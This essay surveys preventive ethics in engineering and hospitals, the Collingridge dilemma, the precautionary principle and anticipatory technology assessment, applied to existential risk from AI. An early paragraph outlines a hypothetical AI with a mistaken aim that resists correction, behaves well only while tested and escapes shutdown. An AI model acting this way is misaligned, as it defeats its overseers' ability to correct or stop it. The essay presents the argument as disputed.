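# Applied and Professional Ethics as a Means of Preventing Technology Risks, Including Existential Risk from AI

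## What preventive ethics is and what it is meant to prevent

Preventive ethics is ethical work that people do to stop a harm or a moral conflict before it arises. Most institutional ethics comes after the damage, when courts, disciplinary boards and commissions of inquiry judge conduct. The term has two established uses. Engineers, and the philosophers who teach them, use it for the duties that protect the public from dangerous technology and bad professional conduct. In hospitals, it means efforts to find the sources of moral disputes among patients, relatives and staff, and to deal with them early. Whether similar work could help with advanced AI (systems at or beyond the present frontier, able to carry out long tasks with little supervision) is a newer question, and the answer depends a good deal on which of the two traditions one has in mind.

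Preventive ethics is part of applied ethics, which uses moral reasoning to decide practical questions, such as whether anyone should build a given technology. Much of it also belongs to professional ethics, the special standards that bind members of a profession beyond ordinary morality and law. The entry on ethics and engineering in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two senses of engineering ethics. The first is a theory of how ordinary morality should guide engineering. The second resembles law in that it applies only to engineers, and the work consists of interpreting, applying and justifying their special standards. Anyone who finds a moral argument against building a machine weak can ignore it without penalty, but a professional standard binds members of the profession even when they find the reasoning behind it weak.

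The gravest harms people have proposed to prevent in this way are existential. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Such a loss could happen even if people survived, for example if civilisation collapsed and never recovered.

The argument for placing advanced AI in this category is that people could lose control of it, meaning that they could no longer correct or stop a system that acts against their interests. Developers train such systems on data and feedback instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, so they cannot read the code to learn what aims a system has acquired. Training that rewards good results may produce a system that pursues the intended aim, or one that pursues something else that earned the same reward. Staying in operation, holding resources and avoiding alteration are useful for a great many aims,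 so a capable system with a wrong aim would have reason to resist correction and to behave well while it is being tested. If companies and governments have by then given it access to computers, money and infrastructure, they may notice the fault only when they can no longer switch the system off. The argument does not assume that the system is malicious or conscious. Each of its steps is open to dispute, and some researchers reject the conclusion altogether.

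### The engineering account

Charles E. Harris, a philosopher who helped start the engineering ethics course at Texas A&M University in the early 1990s, gives the most explicit definition of preventive ethics for engineering. In *Engineering Ethics Education at Texas A&M*, a retrospective on that work, he gives the short form as "Do no harm." The longer form has two components.

Engineers' professional duties have two components. One consists of rules against particular kinds of misconduct. Engineers must not break a confidence without justification, hide a conflict of interest that could corrupt their professional judgement, or practise outside their field of competence. The other is a more general duty to take "due care" or "reasonable care" for the public in all their work, which requires more than the minimum needed to avoid legal trouble. Engineers must try to prevent problems and, where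 practical, find and correct those that other engineers have caused. Codes of ethics rarely spell out this second duty. Harris derives it from the paramountcy clause, the rule in most engineering codes that the safety, health and welfare of the public come first.

By Harris's count, about 80 per cent of the code of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), the American body for licensed engineers, regulates specific misconduct. In a later essay he gives the same figure for preventive ethics as a whole and extends it to most other engineering codes, so it is best treated as one careful reader's rough estimate. The duty to look ahead, which is the part of preventive ethics most relevant to a dangerous technology, rests largely on a single clause, while the detailed provisions deal with matters such as disclosure and confidentiality.

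Harris gives preventive ethics three features:

- It protects the public from harm, whether the harm comes from a technology or from the misconduct or carelessness of engineers.
- It is mandatory. The codes contain its precepts or imply them, and for an engineer whom the state has registered they may also be law.
- It is independent of personal ideals. An engineer who sees nothing wrong with a private stake in a supplier must still disclose it, because the profession has set the standard and the engineer's own conscience has no vote.

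This account grew out of a history of accidents. A mining disaster in Wyoming led to the first state board for registering engineers in the United States, and a gas explosion at a Texas school led that state to require registration too. The collapse of the Hyatt Regency walkway and the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia raised public concern about safety. Harris recalls that his course at first focused on such "disaster cases" and the core topics of the codes, as did the first edition of his textbook. So engineers have mostly tried to prevent harm by studying past failures and turning the lessons into duties for later projects.

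### Aspirational ethics, and where rules run out

Harris came to think that professional ethics could not be only about prevention. If the point of a profession were only to avoid misconduct and harm, the surest way to comply would be never to enter it. Medicine exists to promote health, and law to promote justice. He proposes that engineering exists to promote the material basis of human well-being. He finds this aim in the word "welfare" in the paramountcy clause, which adds something positive to the protective words "safety" and "health".

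He calls this side of the subject aspirational ethics, the part of professional ethics that aims at doing good beyond what is required. It reverses the three features above, since its aim is positive, it leaves individuals to decide how and how far to pursue that aim, and it rests on personal commitment. For example, in the 1930s a group of General Electric engineers did what no code could have demanded of them and worked unpaid overtime, despite considerable scepticism, to develop a sealed-beam headlight that greatly reduced accidents at night.

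The headlight also prevented harm, so the boundary between preventive and aspirational ethics is less obvious than the labels suggest. In Harris's scheme, it depends on whether the profession may demand the act. He uses the term "supererogatory preventive acts" for conduct that protects the public but goes beyond duty, such as an engineer's protest against a chemical emission from the plant when its harmfulness is in dispute. He cites a ruling by the NSPE's Board of Ethical Review about an engineer who objected to excessive cost and delay on a defence contract. The Board held that the engineer had no duty to protest, only a right to do so "as a matter of personal conscience". Under this scheme, uncertainty about a harm can make an otherwise mandatory act optional. That is a serious matter for technologies whose dangers experts dispute, including advanced AI.

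A second difficulty concerns the form preventive ethics has taken. Harris (2008) argues in *The Good Engineer* that engineers have pursued prevention mainly through negative rules, which cannot adequately account for some parts of good professional conduct. These include sensitivity to risk, awareness of the social context of technology, respect for nature and commitment to the public good. He thinks virtue ethics, the branch of moral theory concerned with character, serves better here because it leaves more room for judgement and inner motivation.

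Sensitivity to risk, the capacity to notice dangers that nobody has yet identified, is especially hard to require by rule. A negative rule forbids a specific act, so its author must already know that the act is dangerous. A positive rule such as "be alert to hazards" can cover unknown dangers, but an engineer who overlooks a hazard will sincerely believe that he has complied.

Defenders of rules can fairly reply that professions can turn part of this alertness into procedure by requiring a hazard review or a second signature. An engineer who is less alert but has a good checklist may well catch more hazards than an alert one without it. But somebody has to write the checklist, and its items come from known failures. Virtue has a weakness too, because an engineer's sensitivity to risk depends partly on the people around her. Harris accepts social psychologists' finding that good character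 does not reliably produce good conduct unless others support it, and he looks to professional societies for that support.

Taken together, these two strands of Harris's work leave a problem that he does not fully resolve. Due care is mandatory, but it depends on a quality of mind that is a virtue, and the profession can encourage virtues but not require them.

### Preventive ethics in medicine

Preventive ethics in medicine dates from the early 1990s in the United States. Until then, clinical ethics had mostly meant consultation on request, with staff calling in an ethicist after a dispute broke out over, say, whether to continue life support. Forrow, Arnold and Parker were among those who wanted to widen the field, and they titled their paper *Preventive ethics: expanding the horizons of clinical ethics*. The premise of the preventive approach is that many such disputes develop over time,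 often in ways that recur, and that someone could have stepped in sooner.

Writers have since developed at least five approaches to preventive ethics, according to Schürmann's (2022) *Prävention von moralischen Problemen in der Patientenversorgung*, a Basel dissertation on preventing moral problems in patient care. The obstetrician Frank Chervenak and the philosopher Laurence McCullough hold that each physician has a duty to anticipate conflicts and address them through informed consent, negotiation and respectful persuasion. In a second approach, an ethicist goes to patients with life-threatening illness before any conflict has begun. A third makes prevention a hospital programme, and a fourth makes it a step in designing new neurological and assistive devices. A fifth uses a series of ethical discussions that starts with one clinician's own reflection and ends with a formal consultation.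 The approaches differ on who is responsible and on whether that person should try to change single decisions, working processes or the whole organisation.

The largest hospital programme belongs to the Veterans Health Administration, which provides health care to former members of the American armed forces. Its staff primer, *Preventive Ethics* (Fox, Bottrell and colleagues, 2007), defines preventive ethics as work that an individual or group does on behalf of a health care organisation to address systemic ethics issues. This work aims to narrow the "ethics quality gap", the difference between a hospital's practice in a given area and best practice. The primer gives the example of an operation that the surgeon performs perfectly on a patient who is entirely satisfied. If nobody properly told the patient what the procedure was, the care was still poor in one respect, and no measure of surgical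 skill or patient satisfaction would reveal it.

A small team closes such a gap through a six-step cycle known by the acronym ISSUES. The surgical case can serve as an example.

1. *Identify an issue.* The team looks for problems proactively, without waiting for a complaint. It notes that patients sign consent forms they have not understood, and it states a goal for improvement.
2. *Study the issue.* Its members draw a diagram of the process, here from referral to signature. They collect data on best practice and on current practice, and restate the goal in terms of the gap between them.
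3. *Select a strategy.* They search for the root cause. Perhaps surgeons ask for consent on the morning of the operation, when there is no time for questions. The team lists possible remedies and picks one, such as moving the conversation to an earlier visit.
4. *Undertake a plan.* Before making the change, they settle how they will carry it out and how they will measure its effect.
5. *Evaluate and adjust.* They check whether the staff made the change as planned and, separately, whether it worked.
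6. *Sustain and spread.* They keep monitoring, and pass the remedy on to other departments.

Starting in early 2008, the administration introduced the model in all 153 of its medical centres, each of which must have a preventive ethics team. Practitioners there report that one of the hardest parts is establishing the ethical standard against which to measure a gap. Teams can use the cycle to close a gap, but they have to get the standard from another source.

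Fox and colleagues, who are hospital ethicists, take much the same view of rules as Harris. They cite an all-employee survey that showed a strongly bureaucratic culture in their organisation, and they warn that too much emphasis on rules leads to "moral mediocrity", or to something worse when employees conclude that where there is no rule there is no problem. While Harris focuses on the engineer's character, they propose changing the system in which employees work, through reminders, redesigned procedures and incentives. They acknowledge that this approach also carries risk. An independent audit had found cases in which staff seemed to value meeting targets above ethics, and Fox and colleagues suspect that the administration's own system of targets and rewards encouraged this.

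Schürmann, Gabriele Vaitaityte and Stella Reiter-Theil interviewed 20 health professionals at two university hospitals in Basel for *Preventing moral conflicts in patient care* (2023), to find out what a team should look for if it wants to act early. They distinguished risk factors, which raise the chance that a moral problem will arise, from early indicators, which show that one is arising or already exists. In terms borrowed from disease prevention, risk factors call for primary prevention and early indicators for secondary prevention, before positions harden. The interviewees named 21 early indicators and 34 risk factors, including patient vulnerability, differing values, scarce resources and a poor ethical climate in the team. When they rated a set of factors and indicators from 1 to 5, inadequate communication scored highest among the risk factors (4.40) and a staff member's conflict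 of conscience scored highest among the indicators (4.65), while a gut feeling scored 4.00.

These are the opinions of a few people with an unusual interest in ethics, and the three researchers state that the results do not generalise. Schürmann and his colleagues then collected 99 risk factors from the literature and found 87 of them in the records of 204 ethics consultations at the same hospitals between 2012 and 2020. Patient vulnerability was present in every case, absent or unclear hospital policies in 97 per cent and shift work in 83 per cent. Because the series contains only cases that had already led to a consultation, there is no comparison group, and the percentages cannot show which factors caused the trouble. Shift work, for example, may be just as common in care that raises no moral problems, since hospitals run on shifts.

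The best evidence on whether early intervention works is mixed. It comes from studies of ethicists who visit intensive care patients without waiting for a request. Schürmann reports a randomised trial by Schneiderman and colleagues, with 551 patients in seven intensive care units, in which such visits shortened stays and time on a ventilator with no difference in mortality. Another randomised trial, by Andereck and colleagues with 384 patients in one unit, found no significant reduction in length of stay, futile treatment or cost. One proposed explanation is that the visits help only where risk factors or early signs are present, which would make detection the valuable part. A before-and-after study in six units gives this some support. After staff began to use a screening tool, they held more family conferences and called in ethicists more often, and moral distress fell among nurses, though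 not among physicians. Days in intensive care are an indirect measure of moral conflict, but researchers can count them, and most other fields of preventive ethics have less evidence than these two conflicting trials.

### Recurring problems and new technologies

Medicine can run such trials because its moral problems recur. The Basel interviewees encountered them more than once a week on average. A hospital that changes its consent procedure in spring can compare the records by autumn, and if the change has failed, a second attempt can still help later patients.

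Engineers of established structures have fewer failures to learn from, since bridges seldom fall, but they can draw on past failures and on the standards that embody those lessons. The makers of a new technology have neither, and the second step of the hospital cycle requires data on best practice and current practice, which don't exist for a system that nobody has used yet. Harris encountered the same problem on a small scale in his teaching. He recalls that computer science students in particular complained that his course had little to do with their subject, and he conceded that they had a point, because he had found only a few cases in which computers were central and most came from civil and mechanical engineering. Researchers have developed formal methods of anticipation that use scenarios and expert judgement to make up for missing cases.

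The first accident with a new technology usually sets a precedent that people can learn from. Existential risks are different because an accident that ended human life, or human control over the future, would leave nobody able to apply the lesson.

Some of medicine's experience may still carry over. The Basel interviewees named factors such as poor communication, steep team hierarchy, wrong incentives and overwork, none of which is unique to hospitals. An AI company could look for these in its own teams before its systems harmed anyone, much as a hospital looks for them before a dispute. This is an inference from what clinicians believe about clinics, so nobody should rely on it heavily. Better communication also makes it more likely that a danger known to one engineer reaches the person who can act on it, but it does not reveal dangers that no one has seen.

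### A design that meets every standard

The scope of the definition is easiest to judge from a borderline case. Suppose an engineer reviews the plans for a footbridge. The design meets every applicable standard, and her colleagues are satisfied with it. She suspects that a dense crowd could make the deck sway in a way the standards do not cover, but she has no calculation to prove it.

She has hidden nothing and is working within her competence, so she could sign the plans without breaking any rule against misconduct. Due care requires more than staying out of legal trouble, because it includes removing possible problems. On Harris's definition, she therefore has a duty, not merely a right, to pursue her doubt by attempting the calculation, telling whoever is responsible for the design, and asking for a test. If her superiors listen and disagree, the harm is in dispute, like that of the chemical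 emission, and any further protest looks supererogatory. The ethics of whistleblowing covers when a professional may or must go outside the organisation.

Professions adopt common standards because individual judgement is unreliable, and little would get built if every unease could hold up a project. These are good reasons not to let a private doubt decide whether a project goes ahead, but weaker reasons not to treat it as a sign that something may be wrong. The Basel clinicians treated a gut feeling or a troubled conscience as such a sign. The preventive measure they rated highest, at 4.50 out of 5, was an early conversation with a colleague, which would take an afternoon on the bridge project.

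To take such a conversation further, Harris taught his students to sort a disagreement into questions of fact, concept, application and moral weight. Here the fact in dispute is whether the deck will sway. The concept is safety. If "safe" means "in accordance with the standards", the engineer has no case, but if it means "unlikely to injure anyone", she may have a strong one. Students then practised "line drawing", in which they compared a doubtful case with cases whose moral status was clear. An engineer who signs despite test results showing that the deck will fail is at one end of the line, and one who dislikes the look of the bridge is at the other. The engineer in the example is somewhere between them, and each piece of evidence she gathers moves her closer to the first.

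The definition passes the test, but it requires less than a worried public might hope for. It obliges the engineer to inquire and speak up, but not to prevail, and it helps only if she notices the problem. Line drawing also requires clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable cases for comparison, which someone must already have collected. For a footbridge, compliance with the standards is at least good evidence of safety, because they draw on a long record of bridges that stood or fell. A new technology has few standards, based on little experience, so a design can meet them all even though no one has examined the hazard that matters.

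## The Collingridge dilemma and the cost of acting too late

Experience would eventually supply the missing standards, but by then people may have arranged their businesses and towns around the technology. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, its makers could still change it easily, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify the change. Once the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Scholars now call this the Collingridge dilemma. A regulator can fail for lack of either information or power, so solving one problem is not enough.

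### Dust, smog and lead

The information problem already existed in the early years of the motor car. Commercial Motor's *Royal Commission on the Motor Car Acts* (1905), an article in the British trade press, gives dust as the main cause of public feeling against cars. In Hansard (1906), the record of the British Parliament, a member for a Cheshire seat asked what the government would do for farmers suffering from the dust. The minister, John Burns, replied that local bodies in Cheshire and elsewhere had complained, and that he was sending their resolutions to a Royal Commission.

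The dust was a real nuisance, but a commission that acted on every complaint about it would have recommended better road surfaces and done nothing about exhaust. Arie Haagen-Smit did not discover until the 1950s that car emissions were causing photochemical smog in Los Angeles, as the environmental lawyer Edward Parson (2016) recounts in *Social Control of Technological Risks*. By then the car was hard to replace. *Locked into the car* (2018), a study from the Australian Council of Learned Academies (ACOLA), attributes the success of the petrol engine to interoperable parts, mass production, low prices and clever marketing. Rural living and the use of land for roads and parking grew along with it.

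Leaded petrol is a better example of the power problem, because people knew that lead was poisonous long before anyone added it to fuel. In the 1930s the leading scientific authority on environmental lead was Robert Kehoe, who was also medical director of the company that sold the additive. Genus and Stirling write that his findings came to determine the threshold for safe exposure, and that this threshold was wrong. According to a European Environment Agency chapter on leaded petrol, lead appears to harm a developing brain at any level. Refiners, carmakers and drivers had meanwhile come to depend on the additive, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped only in 2021. Lead from petrol, paint and other products remains in soil and house dust even after a complete ban.

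Powerful interests can also delay information. Parson cites Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, who argue that when nobody is sure how large a catch a fish stock can sustain, those who profit from fishing push for the optimistic estimate. Overfishing follows, even where laws exist to prevent it.

Parson points out that industrial democracies have greatly reduced many kinds of pollution, usually after a delay, so the dilemma does not make control of technology impossible, as a literal reading would imply. They did best where the technology was new but the way it caused harm was familiar. Regulating a new factory process that emits a well-studied pollutant, for example, requires no new science. Control was slow and bitterly contested in cases such as smog, acid rain and ozone depletion, where scientists had only just identified the kind of harm involved. Parson puts artificial intelligence in another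 difficult group, technologies that each include many activities with different risks. A rule that targets such a technology as a whole may miss the dangerous activities.

### Keeping a technology correctable

Collingridge wanted societies to choose technologies they could still correct after discovering a mistake, because he did not expect better forecasts to resolve the dilemma. He called such technologies corrigible. One test of corrigibility is the control cost, his term for the cost of applying a remedy if a decision turns out to be wrong. Where nobody knows that cost in advance, he preferred the option with low fixed costs, because less money is lost if people have to abandon it.

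A region that expects to need more electricity can order one very large power station that takes ten years to build, or add small plants one at a time. If demand falls short of the forecast, a region with small plants can stop ordering them, while a region with the large station has already spent most of the money. If the forecast is right, the region with small plants may well pay more for its power in return for that flexibility. An error in the forecast can also be hard to see. Planners who fear shortages build for high demand, consumers respond by using more, and the growth appears to prove the planners right. Collingridge called this the hedging circle.

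Collingridge's warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He studied them in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle, and concluded that societies should avoid decisions they cannot take in small steps.

Nuclear power is also an awkward case for Collingridge. Parson accepts that its risks are hard to calculate, but he argues that operators have controlled them remarkably well. Chernobyl, the one accident he counts as locally catastrophic, killed roughly 35 people soon afterwards, and he uses a projection of about 4,000 eventual cancer deaths, though such projections vary widely. He compares this with an estimated 13,200 deaths from coal-fired electricity in the United States in 2010 alone. Nuclear operators run a small number of sites, with trained staff and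 several layers of protection, and almost nobody opposes strict control. Concentrating the technology in a few large plants therefore makes it easier to supervise, even though it also makes each reactor expensive to abandon. By contrast, any one hobbyist can easily give up the gene-editing kits that Parson found on sale for about $200, but no regulator can watch every hobbyist. Collingridge was concerned with the cost of reversing a decision and Parson mostly counts deaths, so both may be right about reactors. Still, a technology's small scale and low price are a poor guide to whether society as a whole can correct it.

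Collingridge also wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say in it. Genus and Stirling object that he never explained how to identify them or how to give them influence over more powerful interests.

### Technology as a social experiment

Ibo van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, takes up that problem by borrowing from medical research. He calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience with it in use to judge its risks and benefits. Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a camera and a display, was experimental when it came out, whereas a new bridge of a known design is not. Some social effects will appear only after release, so release is an experiment on society, and van de Poel wants people to run it deliberately. Brey (2017), in *Ethics of Emerging Technology*, explains that this changes the question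 from whether the technology is acceptable, which nobody can yet say, to whether it is acceptable to experiment with it.

Medical researchers ask each subject for informed consent, and the engineering ethicists Martin and Schinzinger proposed the same standard for technology. Van de Poel finds it unworkable. An explosion at a chemical plant would hit the whole neighbourhood, so requiring everyone's consent would give every neighbour a veto. People also cannot give informed consent to a risk that is still unknown. He therefore takes the obligations in three codes for research on human subjects (the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the American federal rules), sorts them under four principles of medical ethics, and adapts them to technology. His published paper lists sixteen conditions under the four principles, although Brey's summary lists thirteen under three.

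| Principle | Conditions for a responsible experiment |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | Use other reasonable means of learning first, such as laboratory tests; monitor the results while protecting privacy; be able and willing to adapt or stop; contain the risks; scale up gradually; keep the design flexible and avoid lock-in; do not undermine society's resilience |
| Doing good | Have reasonable grounds to expect social benefits; settle who is responsible for running, monitoring and stopping the experiment |
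| Respect for autonomy | Inform the people affected; obtain approval from democratically legitimate bodies; let the people affected influence the experiment; let them withdraw |
| Justice | Exclude vulnerable people, protect them or make sure they benefit; distribute hazards and benefits fairly; make harm reversible or, where that is impossible, compensate for it |

Each condition must be met unless a stronger moral reason overrides it. Van de Poel offers the conditions as a framework for argument, to be revised with experience. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies this framework to AI at work. The framework suits that setting well because if a scheduling system treats some employees badly, they can complain, and the employer can switch it off.

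### Errors that nobody notices or survives

In a discussion of biofuels, *The Need for Governance by Experimentation* observes that calling something an experiment implies that someone can cancel or adjust it. To do that, someone has to notice the bad result, trace it to the right cause, and still have the means to act.

The harms of a new technology can be hard to notice. Refrigerators that used chlorofluorocarbons worked well and gave their owners no reason to complain. In the 1970s the chemists Molina and Rowland worked out that chlorine from these compounds could destroy ozone in the stratosphere. Careful monitoring of the refrigerators, or of their owners' health, would not have revealed this, because people have to know what to measure. *Editors' Overview*, the introduction to a journal issue on technology and experiments, summarises a related argument by the philosopher Peter Kroes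 that control loses its standard scientific meaning when the experiment is a whole social system. A laboratory scientist sets the conditions of an experiment from outside it, whereas the people who watch a new technology spread are part of the experiment.

The other requirement is to survive the error. Parson counts the pattern of late but eventual regulation as a success only if nature can withstand the delay without collapsing suddenly. Van de Poel's last condition also depends on survival, since after human extinction there would be nobody to compensate.

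A loss of control over advanced AI would combine the two failures, because developers could scale systems up gradually and see good results for a long time before the first clear error, which nobody could correct. A defender of incremental methods can answer that weaker systems are likely to show the same faults earlier, in forms that developers can study and repair. The disagreement is about whether small early failures resemble the large late one. If they do, Collingridge's remedy is also available for AI.

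### The case for acting first

Nick Bostrom argues in *Existential Risks* (2002) that trial and error cannot work for any existential risk. In his account, people learned to manage wars, epidemics and industrial accidents by living through them, and this history shaped their institutions and even their sense of fear. An existential disaster offers "no opportunity to learn from errors", so people would have to foresee new kinds of threat, act decisively before any disaster, and accept the economic cost and moral drawbacks of doing so. He expects markets to supply too little protection because everyone benefits from it whether or not they paid for it.

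Bostrom's example of the first man-made existential risk is the first atomic bomb test. Some of the people involved feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom counts it as a risk at the time because people have to base decisions on what they know when they make them. His later paper *Existential Risk* (2013) adds that humanity's long survival gives little reason for optimism about man-made dangers, because humanity has no record of surviving those.

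It is also hard to tell from a good outcome whether a risk was managed well. Parson describes fears that early recombinant DNA research and particle colliders could cause extreme catastrophe. Experts assessed the risks, the research went ahead, and nothing terrible happened. He leaves open whether this was sound risk management or luck, because the experts knew so little that their assessments may have been closer to ritual than analysis.

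In an essay for IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the sociologist Steve Fuller argues that people are not powerful enough to build something that would annihilate everyone, and that they are strong enough to recover from their errors. Also writing for IEET, he complains that Bostrom treats risk only as a threat and ignores the opportunities in radical change. If Fuller is right about recovery, trial and error remains possible, though the errors would do terrible harm. But his claim is a forecast about technologies that do not exist yet, and past recoveries are not enough to support it. It also does little to rule out the possibility that people survive but permanently lose control of their future.

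Van de Poel's more practical worry is that anticipation draws attention to thrilling but improbable scenarios. In nanotechnology, people discussed "grey goo", tiny self-copying robots that consume the planet, while more likely problems got less attention. Even Eric Drexler, who originated the scenario, later agreed that other concerns deserved more attention. This is a reason to examine how a supposed catastrophe would happen before spending money on it, but it doesn't make trial and error any safer where the danger is real.

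The philosopher Hans Jonas had already proposed a rule for such cases in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979. He argued that when a technology could have apocalyptic effects, the bad prognosis should carry more weight than the good one. One of his reasons, close to Collingridge's, is that evolution takes small steps and can continue despite mistakes, whereas modern technology takes large steps and gathers momentum that makes it hard to stop. His main reason is the moral one that people may gamble with what belongs to them, but humanity's existence belongs to no one. Jonas would let a leader risk everything to escape a supreme evil, but never just to improve a life that is already tolerable.

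### Can precaution forbid everything?

The precautionary principle in environmental law is similar to Jonas's rule and comes in weaker and stronger versions. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education programme at the University of Texas, quotes two of them in a discussion of AI. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The stronger Wingspread statement, from later in the 1990s, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

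The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers the precautionary principle "hopelessly vague" about how much precaution to take, and also incoherent, because regulation carries risks of its own. Halting AI development might prevent an accident, but it might also prevent the creation of new vaccines that would have saved lives. If a threat of serious harm is enough to forbid an action, the principle forbids both developing AI and stopping its development, so nobody can obey it.

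This objection succeeds against the strong version when people apply that version to every threat. Most of it doesn't apply to the Rio wording, which bans nothing and only removes one excuse for delay. Philosophers have since tried to defend a firmer version. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), Stephen Gardiner limits the principle to cases where decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about the gains they would forgo, and face a realistic threat of an outcome they could not accept. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), Daniel Steel adds that the standard of evidence used to justify a precaution must not also rule it out when applied to the precaution's own side effects.

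Both replies restore coherence by narrowing the principle, and AI fits the narrower versions imperfectly. Few people would say they care little about a cure for cancer. An existential disaster is permanent, whereas a delayed cure usually still arrives. This difference favours caution, although patients die during the delay. But if advanced AI could prevent some other existential disaster, both developing it and delaying it could lead to an unacceptable outcome, and the difference disappears.

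Parson suggests making the precaution correctable too. Governments would regulate early and somewhat too strictly, and would have a duty to loosen or tighten the rules as evidence comes in. He admits that this would move power from elected bodies to technical experts. The proposal also assumes that regulators will give up controls they no longer need, and Collingridge's account of entrenchment gives some reason to doubt this.

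### The 2 per cent threshold

An early fix that fully prevents a later loss is worth the money when the probability of the hazard exceeds the cost of the fix divided by the loss. Suppose the fix costs 1 and the loss would be 50, in the same units. Acting early costs 1 whether or not the hazard is real. Waiting costs nothing if it is not real and 50 if it is, so with a probability *p* the expected cost of waiting is 50*p*. Acting early is therefore cheaper when *p* exceeds 2 per cent.

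The threshold for early action is higher when a hazard can be corrected later. If people were sure to notice the hazard in time and could then repair it for 10, waiting would cost only 10*p*, and early action would be worthwhile only if *p* exceeded 10 per cent. If they had an even chance of noticing in time, the average late cost would be 30, and the threshold would drop to about 3.3 per cent. The case for waiting therefore depends heavily on how confident people can be of a warning. A weak early fix also favours waiting. One that removes only half of the original risk saves 25*p* and is worthwhile only above 4 per cent.

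The threshold falls as the loss grows. If an early fix still costs 1, the threshold is 0.02 per cent for a loss of 5,000 and one in 5 million for a loss of 5 million. As the loss grows without limit, the threshold approaches zero, and a hazard of any probability above zero justifies any finite expense. Fuller compares this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which the prospect of eternal damnation outweighs any doubt about whether God exists.

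The rule also cannot compare options once losses are infinite, which is a worse problem than extravagance. People can imagine an unlimited loss from building advanced AI, and another from failing to build the system that would have stopped a plague. Both choices then have an infinite expected loss, so the rule gives no reason to prefer either. It cannot rank partial remedies either. A measure that cuts the chance of catastrophe from 10 per cent to 1 per cent is worth having, yet the expected loss is infinite with or without it.

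One response is to compare the probabilities of catastrophe directly and ignore all smaller losses. That ranks the partial remedies correctly, but it would justify sacrificing almost anything for a tiny reduction in risk. Another is to give the catastrophic loss an enormous but finite value. This restores the threshold, but the threshold may be one in 10 million. For an unprecedented technology, nobody has evidence that could distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in 100 million, so the answer depends on who supplies the estimate.

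Gardiner's requirement that a threat be realistic helps here because it means identifying a credible mechanism before considering the size of the loss. The fear that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere concerned a specific physical reaction, and physicists could calculate whether it would sustain itself. Nobody has a comparable calculation for whether training will give an AI system a dangerous aim, so estimates must rely on weaker evidence, such as the behaviour of earlier systems and the judgement of experts who disagree.

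## Methods for finding ethical problems before a technology is in use

People can investigate a danger only after someone has thought of it, and for most technologies that is the hard step. Physicists could calculate whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere because someone had already thought of the reaction. Since the mid-2000s, philosophers and technology assessors, many of them in Europe, have developed methods for deliberately looking for dangers that no one has thought of yet. They describe what a technology could become and search the description for moral problems. They mostly had medicine, nanotechnology and information technology in mind, so the methods need some adapting before anyone can use them to study a possible loss of control over AI.

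### Generic and forecasting analysis

Ethicists who study an emerging technology (one still in research, development or first introduction) may spend their time on devices that nobody will ever build. If they wait until the facts are known, however, the technology will have become expensive to change. *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies* (2012), by Philip Brey, a philosopher at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, describes both problems and distinguishes two approaches to this uncertainty.

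A generic analysis deals with features that nearly every product of the technology will share. Engineers knew early on that nuclear power stations of any design would produce radioactive waste. Genetic engineering changes genetic material by definition, and some people object to that in itself. Such conclusions require little or no forecasting, so they are fairly reliable, but there are few of them.

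A forecasting analysis predicts particular products, users and consequences, then looks for the ethical problems they would raise. An analyst might predict that doctors will use nanoparticles to carry drugs to a chosen part of the body, then consider patients' privacy and consent. Forecasting uncovers many more problems than generic analysis, though some will concern products that are never made. Brey prefers forecasting to the extent that forecasts can be reliable, and he sees no conflict in using both methods. He also warns against assuming that generic problems are the most serious. Nuclear weapons are one specific product, and they probably matter more morally than anything inherent in nuclear technology.

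The right mix of methods depends on how far the technology has developed. *Anticipating Ethical Issues in Emerging IT* (Brey, 2012) builds on the philosopher Jim Moor's model, in which a technology passes through stages of introduction, permeation and power, and ethical problems multiply as more people use it in more ways. Brey adds an earlier stage of research and development. While scientists are still working on basic techniques, any claim about uses is speculation, so ethicists must rely mostly on generic analysis. Once engineers are designing products, forecasters have some evidence to work from.

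### Ethical technology assessment

Governments and parliaments have commissioned technology assessments since the 1970s, mostly from experts who tried to stay neutral about values. *The case for ethical technology assessment (eTA)* (Palm and Hansson, 2006) proposed a version that concentrates on ethics. An ethicist learns about the technology from its developers and from existing assessments, compares its features and expected effects with moral principles, and reports any conflict to the people who design or regulate it. The ethicist repeats this as the project goes on. *Ethical Impact Assessment and Conventional Impact Assessment* (Nielsen, Gurzawska and Brey, 2015) described an ethicist in this role as one of the developers' "sparring partners".

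The comparison follows a checklist of nine topics: the dissemination and use of information; control, influence and power; social contact patterns; privacy; sustainability; human reproduction; gender, minorities and justice; international relations; and human values. The developers of a care robot for old people would probably think of privacy without the checklist, because the robot has cameras, but the item on social contact might lead them to wonder whether relatives will visit less often once the robot is there.

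Brey objects that Palm and Hansson never specify what the ethicist needs to learn from developers or how to reach a moral finding from it. He also objects that their list omits autonomy, dignity and informed consent. He says it omits distributive justice too, a little unfairly, since the seventh item mentions justice. For dangerous technologies, the method's short time horizon matters more than these gaps. According to Nielsen and colleagues, Palm and Hansson disclaim any "crystal ball ambitions" and work from what developers already know. Later rounds of assessment can catch a gradually growing problem that earlier rounds missed, but they do not help with a fault that stays hidden until it does its damage.

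### Scenarios in which morality changes

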